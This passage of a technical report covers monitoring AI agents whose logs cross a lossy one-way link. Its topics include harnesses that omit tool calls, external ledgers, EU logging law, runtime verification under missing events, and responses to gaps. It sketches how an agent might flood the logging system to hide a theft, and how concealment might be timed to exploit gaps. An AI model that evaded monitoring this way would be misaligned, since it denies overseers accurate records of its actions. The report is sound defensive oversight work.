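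Claims about every action are the most vulnerable to missing records. "The archive holds every action" is false if even one action's record is missing and unrecovered. "No agent broke the rule today" may still be true, but the missing record could show a violation. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, would call the second claim undecidable until other evidence settles it. The auditor can still make a narrower claim about the 99,980 complete runs if the records show which runs those are.

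A violation that the archive shows usually stands, however many other records are missing. The exception is a violation that consists of failing to do something. In a teaching case that Zhao constructed, a firm requires a person to approve every external email with an attachment. The mail gateway delivers one such email, and no surviving record shows an approval. But the firm lost an hour of its approval server's log while moving storage, and the lost hour might have included the approval. Reporting a violation would be a mistake, though losing the log is itself a failing.

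The same thing can happen on a one-way link. If one record in 200 is an approval, the site would lose one about every ten days, and a permitted action would look unauthorized. Before reporting a missing approval, an auditor should check the receiver's list of gaps for that server and period.

### Occurrence, integrity and completeness

Financial auditors have long treated false entries and missing entries as separate problems. As Zhao explains, International Standard on Auditing 315 distinguishes occurrence (recorded events really happened) from completeness (the books record every event). To test occurrence, an auditor takes an entry from the books and looks for evidence that the event took place. To test completeness, the auditor starts from an independent source, such as a third-party confirmation, and looks for the matching entry.

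At the example site, a test of occurrence might take an archived record of an email and look for the delivery in the mail gateway's log. A test of completeness would take a delivery from the gateway's log and look for it in the archive. Even checking all 20 million archived records can't replace the second test.

Integrity, which means that nobody has altered the records, is different from both. In Zhao's case, the agent's log is hash-chained and signed, and it passes verification. It lists three external emails with attachments, while the mail gateway shows four from the agent's account. The signatures can't show whether the log dropped an entry, the agent sent the fourth email by another route, or a person used the same account.

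Zhao also proves a general version of this for cases where the party under audit writes and signs its own log and can leave actions out. An agent might follow the policy in one history and, in a second that is otherwise identical, also send an unapproved email that the log omits. The signed log is the same in both. If no independent record captured the extra email, any rule for reaching a verdict must give the same result in both cases. The policy held in only one of them, so the rule can't safely return a verdict that it held. Depositing a hash of the log with an outsider doesn't help, because the hash covers the same entries.

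Nian and colleagues measure integrity and completeness separately. They grade integrity on four levels: no protection, append-only, hash-chained and signed. They measure completeness by the share of relevant actions that appear in the record and by how much of the run's structure is missing. A log can reach the top level of integrity and still omit many actions. Nian and colleagues leave open how to distinguish a step that never happened from one that nobody recorded, though they suggest that markers at the start and end of each phase may help.

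Because a program can skip an event before numbering it, an archive can be signed, unbroken and still incomplete.

### Records that the software never wrote

The program that runs an AI agent, called a harness, passes messages between the model and its tools and usually also writes the record of the run. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept an append-only log, and one of those added its own checksum. The other thirteen had neither. A language model made these judgements from the source code, and a model from another vendor agreed on fifteen of the sixteen. Human annotators rechecked some of the paper's other findings but not this one.

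Dai and colleagues also ran five harnesses on fourteen coding tasks and compared the resulting records with a ledger kept outside the harness. One harness, SWE-agent, accepts only one tool call per turn. If the model sends more than one, SWE-agent refuses the reply and asks for a single call, but it records neither the reply nor the refusal. It also omits both when it rejects a call's arguments. In runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 19 of 28 SWE-agent records were missing tool calls, although the records looked complete and nobody had tampered with the software.

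SWE-agent blocked these calls, so they had no outside effect. An auditor may still want to know that an agent tried to delete a directory. The example site's loss account would not show the attempt, because the gateway counts only the calls that reach it and the harness does not forward blocked calls. To detect them, the site needs to count the calls the model generates as well as those the tools execute.

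Across all the harnesses, Dai and colleagues found that 33 of the 365 records they had not altered (9 per cent) were misleading. Nearly all of the 33 came from SWE-agent, so the overall rate is a poor guide for a site using a different harness.

In a separate test, another harness, aider, was given a hash chain and made to write false records. It left out a reply from the model in 14 runs and added an invented sentence in another 14. All 28 records passed the hash-chain check because aider had computed the chain over the false version.

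Careful reading did not reliably detect altered records either. Dai and colleagues made one small change to each of 115 records and asked three language models and a human panel to identify the altered ones. One model flagged 49 per cent of the altered copies and 5 per cent of the originals. Another flagged 85 per cent of the altered copies but also 42 per cent of the originals. The human panel flagged 37 per cent of the altered copies and 10 per cent of the originals. When the change was a missing reply in an aider record, two models asked directly whether the record was faithful couldn't tell the incomplete records from the faithful ones. A site that relies on a language model to read its archive shouldn't expect the model to notice missing entries.

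The outside ledger worked much better. One part logs every message between the harness and the model, and another logs every process that starts and every file that changes. The comparison goes in both directions, like an auditor's tests:

- Anything in the ledger but not in the harness's record is an omission.
- Anything in the harness's record but not in the ledger is an invention or a change.

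In their strictest test, Dai and colleagues fixed the comparison rules before the runs. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and wrongly flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. An earlier test found 109 of 115 alterations, but with only the exceptions chosen in advance, it also wrongly flagged 37 of the 115 original records. Most of these false alarms came from a run's final tool output, which the harness never sends back to the model. After reading the records, the researchers added exceptions that reduced the false alarms to one.

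The ledger can't show whether a harness rewrote the final output, because the message log doesn't capture the change and the process log holds only an exit code, a number that usually shows whether the program succeeded. The ledger also depends on the operator being honest and the harness having no other route to the model. In the strictest test, Dai and colleagues blocked every other network path and checked the operator's honesty by retrieving the model provider's own copies of all 708 calls, which matched the ledger exactly.

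### How far better transmission can help

If 9 per cent of the example site's runs had misleading records, about 9,000 runs a day would be affected, compared with 20 made incomplete by the link. Eliminating link loss would hardly change the total. If the harness omitted almost nothing, the link could be the larger cause of flawed records. The tests covered five harnesses and tasks of at most seven minutes, so they can't show which case applies to a given site.

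Before adding more redundancy, the site can check whether the harness leaves out tool calls by keeping an outside ledger for a sample of its runs. If calls are missing, fixing the harness or extending the ledger to every run will do more for completeness than adding ten more repair packets per block.

A one-way link can still make the ledger more useful by moving each entry within moments to a machine that neither the agent nor the harness can reach. Anyone who later takes over the server cannot rewrite entries that have already arrived. The ledger must hold about 1.08 times as much data as the records it checks. Sending it with the same repair packets and delayed copies as the records would raise the site's traffic from 5.3 to about 11 Mbit/s, or 1.1 per cent of the link's capacity.

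Link loss can produce false findings in this comparison. If the link loses a harness record but delivers the matching ledger entry, the harness appears to have omitted an act. If it loses the ledger entry instead, the harness appears to have invented one. Any mismatch in a known gap should therefore count as unexplained until a delayed copy or the source's own copy settles it. The site should also send the two streams at different times, so that one burst of loss doesn't remove both records of the same act.

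### What the law and standards require

The European Union's AI Act regulates logging for high-risk AI systems. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as border control, and safety components of products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Whether a site's agents count as high-risk depends on what they do.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires such a system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, to monitoring it after it goes on the market, and to monitoring its operation. Article 12 specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, which recognize people at a distance. Their logs must include the times of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match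 and the people who verified the result.

Article 19, which activeMind.legal reproduces, requires providers to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. At the example site, six months of records come to about 4.4 TB.

If the link loses a record and nobody recovers it within the 21 days that the site's source keeps its copy, the provider has generated a log entry and failed to keep it as Article 19 requires. A regulator might not object to a few such losses, but the article makes no exception for them. Keeping the source's copy for six months as well would avoid the problem but take another 4.4 TB of storage.

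Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, sets the start date at 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. It does not change the wording of either article, and the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up version of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows no edits to Article 12.

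The amendment also lets the Commission limit Articles 12 and 19 for some Annex I systems where product law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which. The original Act's exemption for existing systems remains, but is now tied to the new start dates. Systems already on the market or in use by then come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

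Neither article sets an acceptable loss rate or a test of completeness. Article 12 asks for traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system", so a provider has to choose a figure and justify it. Zhao similarly criticises the article for requiring recording without identifying which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a proposed method for finding gaps in compliance, counts missing event types, logging by sampling alone and storage for less than six months as failures, but sets no limit on accidental loss.

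The forthcoming international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, may give more detail. It reached the final-draft stage on 28 August 2026, according to Zhao, and iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* lists the European version under the AI Act, with publication due in June 2027. The scope statement on StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* covers common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events, for use with a risk management system, but includes no loss threshold. The free preview of the earlier draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), contains only the cover pages, so the public material doesn't show whether the detailed requirements include one.

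Nian and colleagues also leave thresholds to each deployment. The example site could adopt its design target of one missing record a month, or at most one incomplete run in about three million. That figure covers only records that the harness wrote, so the site should state separately how often the harness fails to write a record and how the site measured this.

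## How a monitor should treat records it knows are missing

If the example site permanently loses 20 records a day, its monitor can identify which server each one came from, its place in the sequence and roughly when the server created it, but not what it contained. The monitor still has to reach conclusions about the agents, and the operators have to decide whether a gap is reason enough to restrict an agent.

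### Three possible verdicts

Zhao gives a rule for judging claims that every action in a given set met a stated policy. It allows three verdicts:

- **Contradicted:** the records show that an action in the set broke the policy. If the violation is an absence, such as a missing approval, the log that should hold the approval must be complete for the relevant period.
- **Supported:** there is evidence that the records cover every action in the set, and each action met the policy.
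- **Undecidable:** neither of these conditions holds. The auditor then names the record that would have settled the question.

The monitor needs a third verdict, "undecidable", because a gap can leave the same records under two different histories, with the claim true in one and false in the other. If record 1006 is missing, it could have been a routine file read or an unapproved email, and the other records would look the same either way. Any rule applied to the remaining records must give both histories the same verdict, so a definite verdict would be wrong for one of them.

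One well-documented violation is enough to contradict a claim, even if many other records are missing, but supporting the claim requires evidence about every action. In Zhao's case of the firm that lost an hour of its approval log, a monitor can't determine whether one email was approved, because the approval may have been recorded in the lost hour. But the agent sent another email without approval, and the log for that period was complete, so that email alone contradicts the firm's claim that a person approved every such email in March.

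Zhao advises auditors to report a lost log as a record-keeping failure, separately from the verdict.

### Proving that something did not happen

An investigator might ask whether any agent deleted the payroll table between 14:00 and 15:00. If a search of the archive finds nothing, either there was no deletion or its record is missing. He and Yu prove that an empty search rules out a recorded event under five conditions:

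1. Every batch of records that covers the period has a valid signature.
2. The hash chain runs unbroken from batch to batch.
3. No sequence numbers are missing.
4. The reader has the definitions needed to decode the records.
5. The highest number matches a signed note of the last record accepted, which the collector stores separately.

Under these conditions the search included every accepted record, so it would have found any match. The theorem doesn't apply to a deletion that the logging software didn't detect. It also relies on the records' timestamps, so if the servers' clocks can be wrong by a second, the investigator should search an extra second on each side.

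The fifth condition isn't strong enough for a one-way link, because the collector's note can't cover records that never arrived. The site should also require a heartbeat or end marker that the sender created after the period ended.

Even one missing record breaks the third condition, but an investigator can limit the damage by dividing the search. Suppose the only missing record is from server 12, and the records just before and after it are timestamped 0.4 seconds apart. A single search of the whole site would be labelled "gap". Separate searches would be complete for the other 39 servers, and for server 12 outside that 0.4-second interval. The investigator would then need to recover only the missing record to finish the proof.

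### Which rules survive lost records

Runtime verification is a field of computer science in which one program checks another program's events against formal rules. In *What can we monitor over unreliable channels?*, Kauffman, Havelund and Fischmeister (2021) worked out which of the checking program's verdicts remain correct when a channel loses events without any sign of the loss.

When events are missing, a verdict that a rule was satisfied is reliable only if adding events to a history that satisfies the rule could never break it. A verdict that a rule was broken is reliable only if adding events could never repair the violation. The same conditions apply however many events are lost, because a verdict that can withstand any single loss can withstand any number of them.

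| Type of rule | Example | What lost records can do |
|---|---|---|
| Absence | No agent reads the password file | Hide a violation, but not create one |
| Existence | The agent runs a backup at least once | Hide the backup, but not create one |
| Precedence | An approval comes before the first external email | Hide a violation or create a false one |
| Response | A review eventually follows every alarm | Nothing, because no verdict is ever final |

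The last rule never produces a final verdict because a review could always come later. Adding a deadline makes the rule checkable, but then losing the record of a review can cause the monitor to report a violation that didn't happen.

Kauffman and colleagues applied their classification to an earlier survey of software rules by Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett. Of the surveyed rules that applied to a program's whole run, 56.8 per cent were response rules, 5.9 per cent were precedence rules, and 37.2 per cent concerned whether, or how often, something happened. Kauffman and colleagues swap the first two figures in their text. Precedence rules were uncommon in the survey, but it did not cover policies for AI agents. A requirement for prior approval is a precedence rule, so the problem of false violations applies directly to human oversight of agents.

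Records that arrive late cause a similar problem. If an approval arrives as a delayed copy ten minutes after the email it covers, a monitor that reads records in order of arrival would report a violation. The monitor should put records back in sequence order before checking rules. It should also check each record's authentication code first, because Kauffman and colleagues show that if a channel can change events arbitrarily, a monitor can't reliably check any rule that has more than one possible verdict.

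Sequence numbers make many more verdicts usable because they show where records are missing. A missing approval is a real violation if the approval log has no gap in the relevant period. If there is a gap, the monitor cannot tell whether the approval was never given or its record was lost.

A monitor's verdict should also remain valid when missing records arrive later. Joshi, Tchamgoue and Fischmeister (2017), in *Runtime Verification of LTL on Lossy Traces*, call this monotonicity. Their algorithm tests whether a monitor can check a given rule correctly despite temporary losses and, if so, builds one. A site could run such a test on each rule before deployment and mark the ones that need complete records.

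### Tracking every possibility

*Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams* (Kushwaha, Purandare and Dwyer, 2020) shows how a monitor can use the number of missing records. The monitor tracks every state the watched system could be in, and reports a violation only when all of those states are violations.

Suppose that after a person revokes an agent's access to a folder, the agent must not read the folder until someone grants access again. The agent is in one of three states: allowed, revoked or violated. Once it has broken the rule, it stays in the violated state. In each case below, the agent starts in the allowed state.

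| What the monitor has, in order | Possible states at the end | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Two missing records, a revocation, a read | Violated | Certain violation |
| A revocation, one missing record, a read | Allowed or violated | Undecidable |
| One missing record, a grant | Allowed | No violation |
| Two missing records, a grant | Allowed or violated | Undecidable |

In the first case, the two missing records could have left the agent in any of the three states. The revocation then rules out "allowed", and the read turns "revoked" into "violated", so the agent broke the rule whatever the missing records contained. In the second case, the missing record might be a new grant, which would make the read legitimate.

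The last two cases show why the number of missing records matters. A violation involves two records, a revocation and a read, so one missing record can't hide a complete violation, but two can.

Kushwaha and colleagues prove that this method reports a violation exactly when the remaining records make one certain. They also describe the opposite design, which raises an alarm whenever a violation is possible. It misses no violations, but in this example it would raise alarms in the second and fourth cases even if the missing records were harmless. A site could run both designs, sending certain violations to investigators and using possible ones to decide which missing records to recover first.

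They tested the first design on 26 rules, using random sequences of 5 to 10 events. At the lightest loss setting, which would remove about 28 per cent of the events in a long stream, the monitor caught between 60 and 95 per cent of violations, depending on the rule. At the heaviest, which would remove about 74 per cent, it caught between 15 and 71 per cent. The example site loses only one record in a million, so very few of its checks would involve a gap. But the simulated losses were random, and an intruder could choose to remove the one record that would have made a violation certain.

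Sometimes the number of missing records is unknown, as when a server crashes between heartbeats. *Runtime Verification for Timed Event Streams with Partial Information* shows that a monitor can still reach sound verdicts if it has the times when the information stopped and when it became reliable again. The monitor treats any sequence of events that fits into that period as possible.

Other methods update an undecided verdict as records come in. In *Failure-aware Runtime Verification of Distributed Systems*, Basin, Klaedtke and Zalinescu (2015) add a third truth value to true and false to represent a gap in the monitor's knowledge. The monitor replaces it with one of those when enough information arrives. *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* (2019) also uses three truth values, in a language that can compare data in different events, such as the recipient in an approval and the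 recipient of an email.

*A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* applies a similar idea to medical privacy rules. Its algorithm checks as much of a policy as the current log allows and outputs the unchecked remainder as a new, smaller policy. At the example site, this would leave a short list of checks to finish when the delayed copies arrive.

### Bounds on the number of violations

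If the archive shows x violations and m records are missing, the true number is between x and x + m. This holds if each record can reveal at most one violation and no missing record could show that an apparent violation was not real.

The lower limit on the number of violations falls when a violation consists of a missing approval. Suppose the archive shows five emails without approvals, three records are missing, and each approval covers one email. The missing records could be three approvals, leaving two violations, or three more unapproved emails, making eight. In general, if the archive shows x violations and m records are missing, the true number is between x − m, or zero if that is negative, and x + m.

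The sender can narrow the range of possible violations by reporting how many records of each type it created. Kushwaha and colleagues include this kind of count in their framework. If the archive shows no violations and 20 records are missing, there could be up to 20 unapproved emails. If the gateway's totals show that only three of the missing records were emails, the maximum falls to three. The gateway should count the records because a compromised logging program could report emails as file reads.

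### Ignoring, estimating or assuming the worst

An operator who needs a single figure has to make an assumption about the missing records. The table compares three assumptions for a day with 20 million records, 20 of them missing.

| Assumption | Archive shows 2,000 violations | Archive shows none |
|---|---|---|
| Missing records are harmless | 2,000 | 0 |
| Missing records resemble the others | 2,000.002 | At most about 0.000003 expected |
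| Every missing record is a violation | 2,020 | 20 |

The small figure in the last column comes from the rule of three, which gives 95 per cent confidence that the violation rate among the received records is below 3 in 20 million. The choice of assumption matters mainly for rare violations.

*Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) notes that researchers in runtime verification often use probability to infer missing events. In *Inference and Missing Data* (1976), the statistician Donald Rubin set out when missing data can safely be ignored. The main condition is that the data are "missing at random", meaning that, given the data that did arrive, the chance of losing the rest doesn't depend on what the lost data contained.

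A receiver that pauses because its disk is busy meets this condition, since it loses whatever arrives during the pause. Losses that increase with traffic can also meet it if the estimate compares each gap with equally busy periods. The sequence numbers show how busy each period was.

The parsing fault in the site's earlier loss account doesn't meet the condition. It discarded every call to one updated tool and nothing else, so calls to other tools would be a poor guide to the missing ones. The fault was accidental, but it would still have made an estimate wrong.

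The condition also fails if the watched system can influence what the link loses. Suppose an agent steals a file while making thousands of rapid tool calls, which overflow the receiver's buffer and cause it to lose 500 records, including the record of the theft. If one record in 10,000 normally shows a violation, an estimate based on that rate would put the expected number of violations in the gap at 0.05, even though there was at least one.

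The diode makes this harder because the agent can't find out over the link which records the receiver lost. A limit on the sending rate helps more. In Story and den Besten's tests, the receiver kept up with nearly 14,000 packets a second, about 60 times the site's average, so a limit below that rate would stop a flood from overwhelming it. Excess records would then pile up on the server, where the logging program might drop them.

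The received records can't show whether the missing ones were different. The site can get some evidence by recovering missing records from the source's own copy. If it recovers 3,000 and none shows a violation, the violation rate in similar gaps is probably below one in 1,000. This is weak evidence about a gap made by an intruder who also destroyed the source's copy.

### How auditors and election officials handle missing items

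Financial auditors face the same choice when a document in their sample is missing. International Standard on Auditing 530, which covers sampling, calls for a suitable alternative test. If there isn't one, the auditor must treat the item as a deviation from the control being tested.

Suppose an auditor samples 300 emails from the site to test whether people approve them before they are sent. The records show approvals for 298, and the records for the other two are missing and can't be recovered. Counting those two as deviations raises the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the failure rate from about 1 per cent to 2.1 per cent. The auditor concludes that the evidence for the control is weaker, without accusing anyone of sending an unapproved email.

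Election auditors can make worst-case assumptions about missing ballots without applying them to every one. In a risk-limiting audit, officials check a random sample of paper ballots by hand to confirm the reported winner. *Limiting Risk by Turning Manifest Phantoms into Evil Zombies* (Bañuelos and Stark, 2012) shows that when the official list of ballots is incomplete, the audit has to count a missing ballot against the reported winner only if the random sample selects it. The auditors do need an upper limit on the total number of ballots.

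The example site can use sequence numbers to count all the day's records, including the missing ones. To test whether fewer than one record in 1,000 shows a violation, an auditor could choose 3,000 numbers at random from the day's 20 million and count any missing record as a violation. If 20 records were missing, the chance of selecting any of them would be only 0.3 per cent. If 1 per cent of all records were missing, the sample would include about 30 of them, and the site would fail the audit. Counting missing records as violations therefore penalises the site more as the share of lost records grows.

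The auditor must sample from the numbers the sources assigned, since a sample drawn from the archive could never include a missing record. This method suits claims about rates, but a sample of 3,000 would almost certainly miss a single theft among 20 million records.

### When the worst case is unfair

Assuming the worst about missing records can punish people for faults they didn't cause. If one record in 200 is an approval, an unrecovered five-minute outage would lose about 350 approvals. If a lost approval covered an action taken after the outage, that action would appear unauthorized in the archive. Reporting such actions as violations would be wrong, and investigators would soon start to ignore the reports.

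The objection is right about accusations, but an operator can still be cautious in other ways. The same missing approval should leave the verdict on the agent "undecidable" but count as a failure in an estimate of how well the approval process works. If the agent can make large payments, the operator might also require a person to confirm each one until someone finds the record.

Penalizing gaps also discourages whoever controls the logs from losing records on purpose. If a vendor runs both an agent and its logging program, and missing records never count against the vendor, it would benefit from losing any record it expects to show a violation. Penalizing the gap as heavily as the violation would remove that benefit.

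The party that could have prevented the loss should bear the consequences. The vendor shouldn't be penalized if the record and packet numbers suggest that the loss occurred on the link or at the receiver, but it may be responsible if they suggest that the loss occurred before the proxy numbered its packets. Zhao leaves open whether a missing record should ever count as a violation. A monitor can reasonably count it as one when estimating a failure rate or setting permissions, but not when deciding whether a particular person or agent broke a rule.

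### The odds that a gap is deliberate

How suspicious a gap should look depends on how often innocent faults cause one. If concealment causes c gaps a day and faults cause f, the probability that a given gap is concealment is:

c / (c + f)

Suppose someone hides a record once in 10,000 days. With one packet in 50 million lost and no repair, the site would lose 0.4 records a day to faults. If each missing record made its own gap, the probability that a given gap was due to concealment would be 0.0001 / 0.4001, or 0.025 per cent.

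| Innocent gaps | Probability that a gap is concealment | Innocent gaps for each deliberate one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 a day | 0.025% | 4,000 |
| 1 every 53 days | 0.5% | 190 |
| 1 every 1,000 days | 9% | 10 |
| 1 every 10,000 days | 50% | 1 |

The second row allows for bursts. The unexplained losses in Story and den Besten's trials averaged about 21 packets per incident, so the same loss rate would produce a gap only about once every 53 days. The third row assumes that better redundancy reduces innocent gaps to one every 1,000 days. Each remaining gap would then be far more suspicious, and there would be few enough to investigate them all.

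The rate of concealment is a guess, and the probabilities depend heavily on it. If concealment were ten times as common, the third row would show 50 per cent instead of 9. The calculation also leaves out concealment that prevents a record from getting a number, since that creates no gap in the sequence.

The timing of a gap can change the odds that it was deliberate. Suppose agents use the payroll database during 1 per cent of the day. An innocent gap would overlap with that use about 1 per cent of the time. If half of all deliberate gaps overlap with it, an overlap multiplies the odds of concealment by 50. Odds of 1 to 4,000 become 1 to 80, a probability of about 1.2 per cent. Odds of 1 to 10 become 5 to 1, or about 83 per cent.

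That comparison assumes that innocent faults are equally likely at any time. If payroll work makes the server busy, faults will be more common while it runs, and the overlap is weaker evidence. If the receiving computer's overflow counter rises by exactly the number of missing packets, an overflow almost certainly caused the gap, and the investigator then needs to ask why the receiver was overloaded.

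### A response for each kind of gap

The operator should write the response rules before any gap occurs, so that nobody can choose a convenient one afterwards. For the example site, they might look like this:

| What happened | What the operator does |
|---|---|
| A record was missing, but a repair or copy arrived within 11 minutes | Log both times and finish any undecided checks |
| A few records are lost, the cause is clear and the agents involved could do little harm | Mark the gap and recover the records at the next weekly collection |
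| A record is lost from an agent that can take irreversible actions, or the gap overlaps with sensitive work | Recover the record the same day, look for a second source and require approval for risky actions |
| A server goes silent without an end marker, or a recovered record fails its hash check | Stop the agents on that server and preserve its disks |

The monitor should mark every verdict that depends on missing records, so that a later reader doesn't take "no violation found" to mean that no violation occurred. If the records carry a separate counter for each run, the monitor can tell which runs are incomplete and mark only those.

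The best place to look for a missing record is the source's retained copy. The hash in the next record shows whether the recovered version is the original. If the retained copy is also missing, the loss is more serious, because one fault on the link wouldn't explain both losses.

When a record is missing, a second source may show what happened, such as a mail gateway, a database's own log or an outside ledger like the one Dai and colleagues kept. The investigator should use a source that the agent doesn't control. For a missing approval, the investigator should check the server that issued it, because the agent's own statement that it had permission isn't independent evidence.

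*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) lists six interventions that are more flexible than allowing or blocking an action: pause it, refer it to a person, narrow the agent's permissions, modify the action, defer it until a condition is met, or roll it back. After a gap, narrowing the agent's permissions is often enough. For example, the agent can keep reading files and preparing payments while a person approves each payment.

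How much to restrict an agent should depend on what it can do. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents that run networks and computer systems, and proposes specifying which tools an agent may use and what evidence it must provide at each level of autonomy. Applied to missing records, an agent that only answers questions could keep working through a five-minute outage, but one that deletes databases should wait.

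A site can also prevent some gaps from mattering by having its gateway save a record of each irreversible call to the retained copy before carrying out the call. An agent that flooded the logging system would then delay its own irreversible calls instead of causing their records to be lost. This follows the same principle as Tallam's design, which "fails closed", meaning that an action goes ahead only after every relevant control has confirmed it.

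### Stopping a system from the far side of a diode

A restriction has to reach the agents by a separate route, because the diode can't carry it. A person could telephone the server's operator, or a control system could send commands over its own connection. That connection gives an intruder another way into the production network, so it should accept only a short list of authenticated commands.

Restrictions can also give away information. If a pause follows every gap, an agent can infer from a pause that the monitor missed something. The operator can make this inference less reliable by pausing agents at random times as well, which also tests whether the stop command works.

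A stop command may itself fail to arrive. The gateway can instead require a fresh permission every ten minutes before it allows irreversible actions. If the overseers can't see the agents, they don't renew the permission, and the gateway blocks those actions without needing a stop command. But a fault in the control connection also stops legitimate work.

Control AU-5 in SP 800-53, the security catalogue of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, covers logging failures. It requires an organization to alert designated staff within a set time and take any further action the organization has specified. An optional enhancement, AU-5(4), calls for a full or partial shutdown or a reduced mode of operation after specified failures, unless another logging system is available.

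The retained copy could count as the other logging system at the example site, so a link outage would require a shutdown under this enhancement only if the gateways also stopped saving their copy. The site should still restrict irreversible actions when it loses the live stream, because a retained copy only helps investigators afterwards and doesn't let a live monitor interrupt an agent that is about to cause harm.

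### What false alarms cost

If the site halted every agent for an hour after each gap, 0.4 innocent gaps a day would leave it idle for 1.7 per cent of the time, with about 4,000 halts for each act of concealment. With one innocent gap every 1,000 days, there would be about ten halts for each act of concealment. Pausing only the affected server for ten minutes would use up just 0.007 per cent of the capacity of the site's 40 servers, even at 0.4 gaps a day.

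An operator can compare these costs with the harm a response would prevent:

expected benefit = probability of concealment × harm that the response would prevent

A pause that would prevent a $2 million theft has an expected benefit of about $500 when the probability of concealment is 0.025 per cent, and about $180,000 when it is 9 per cent. A ten-minute pause that costs $200 is worthwhile at either probability, but a site-wide halt that costs $50,000 is worthwhile only at 9 per cent. Responding after the theft may prevent much less harm, which is a reason to restrict the most dangerous actions within seconds and leave the rest until the delayed copies have arrived.

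Frequent alarms are also likely to make staff take gaps less seriously after investigating thousands of harmless ones. An automatic halt gives an attacker an easy way to disrupt the site, since deleting one record or unplugging one cable would stop all work. Both problems are smaller if the first response takes little effort and is limited to the affected server.

The site should test its rules on data where it knows the right answers before relying on them. Zhao proposes, but has not run, a test that starts with a complete set of records, adds known violations, deletes some of the records and compares the resulting verdicts with the truth. The example site could use a day whose gaps it has filled from the retained copy. The number of undecidable verdicts would show how much each missing record limits what the monitor can decide. Any "supported" verdict on a false claim, or "contradicted"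 verdict on a true one, would mean that the monitor is drawing conclusions its records don't justify.
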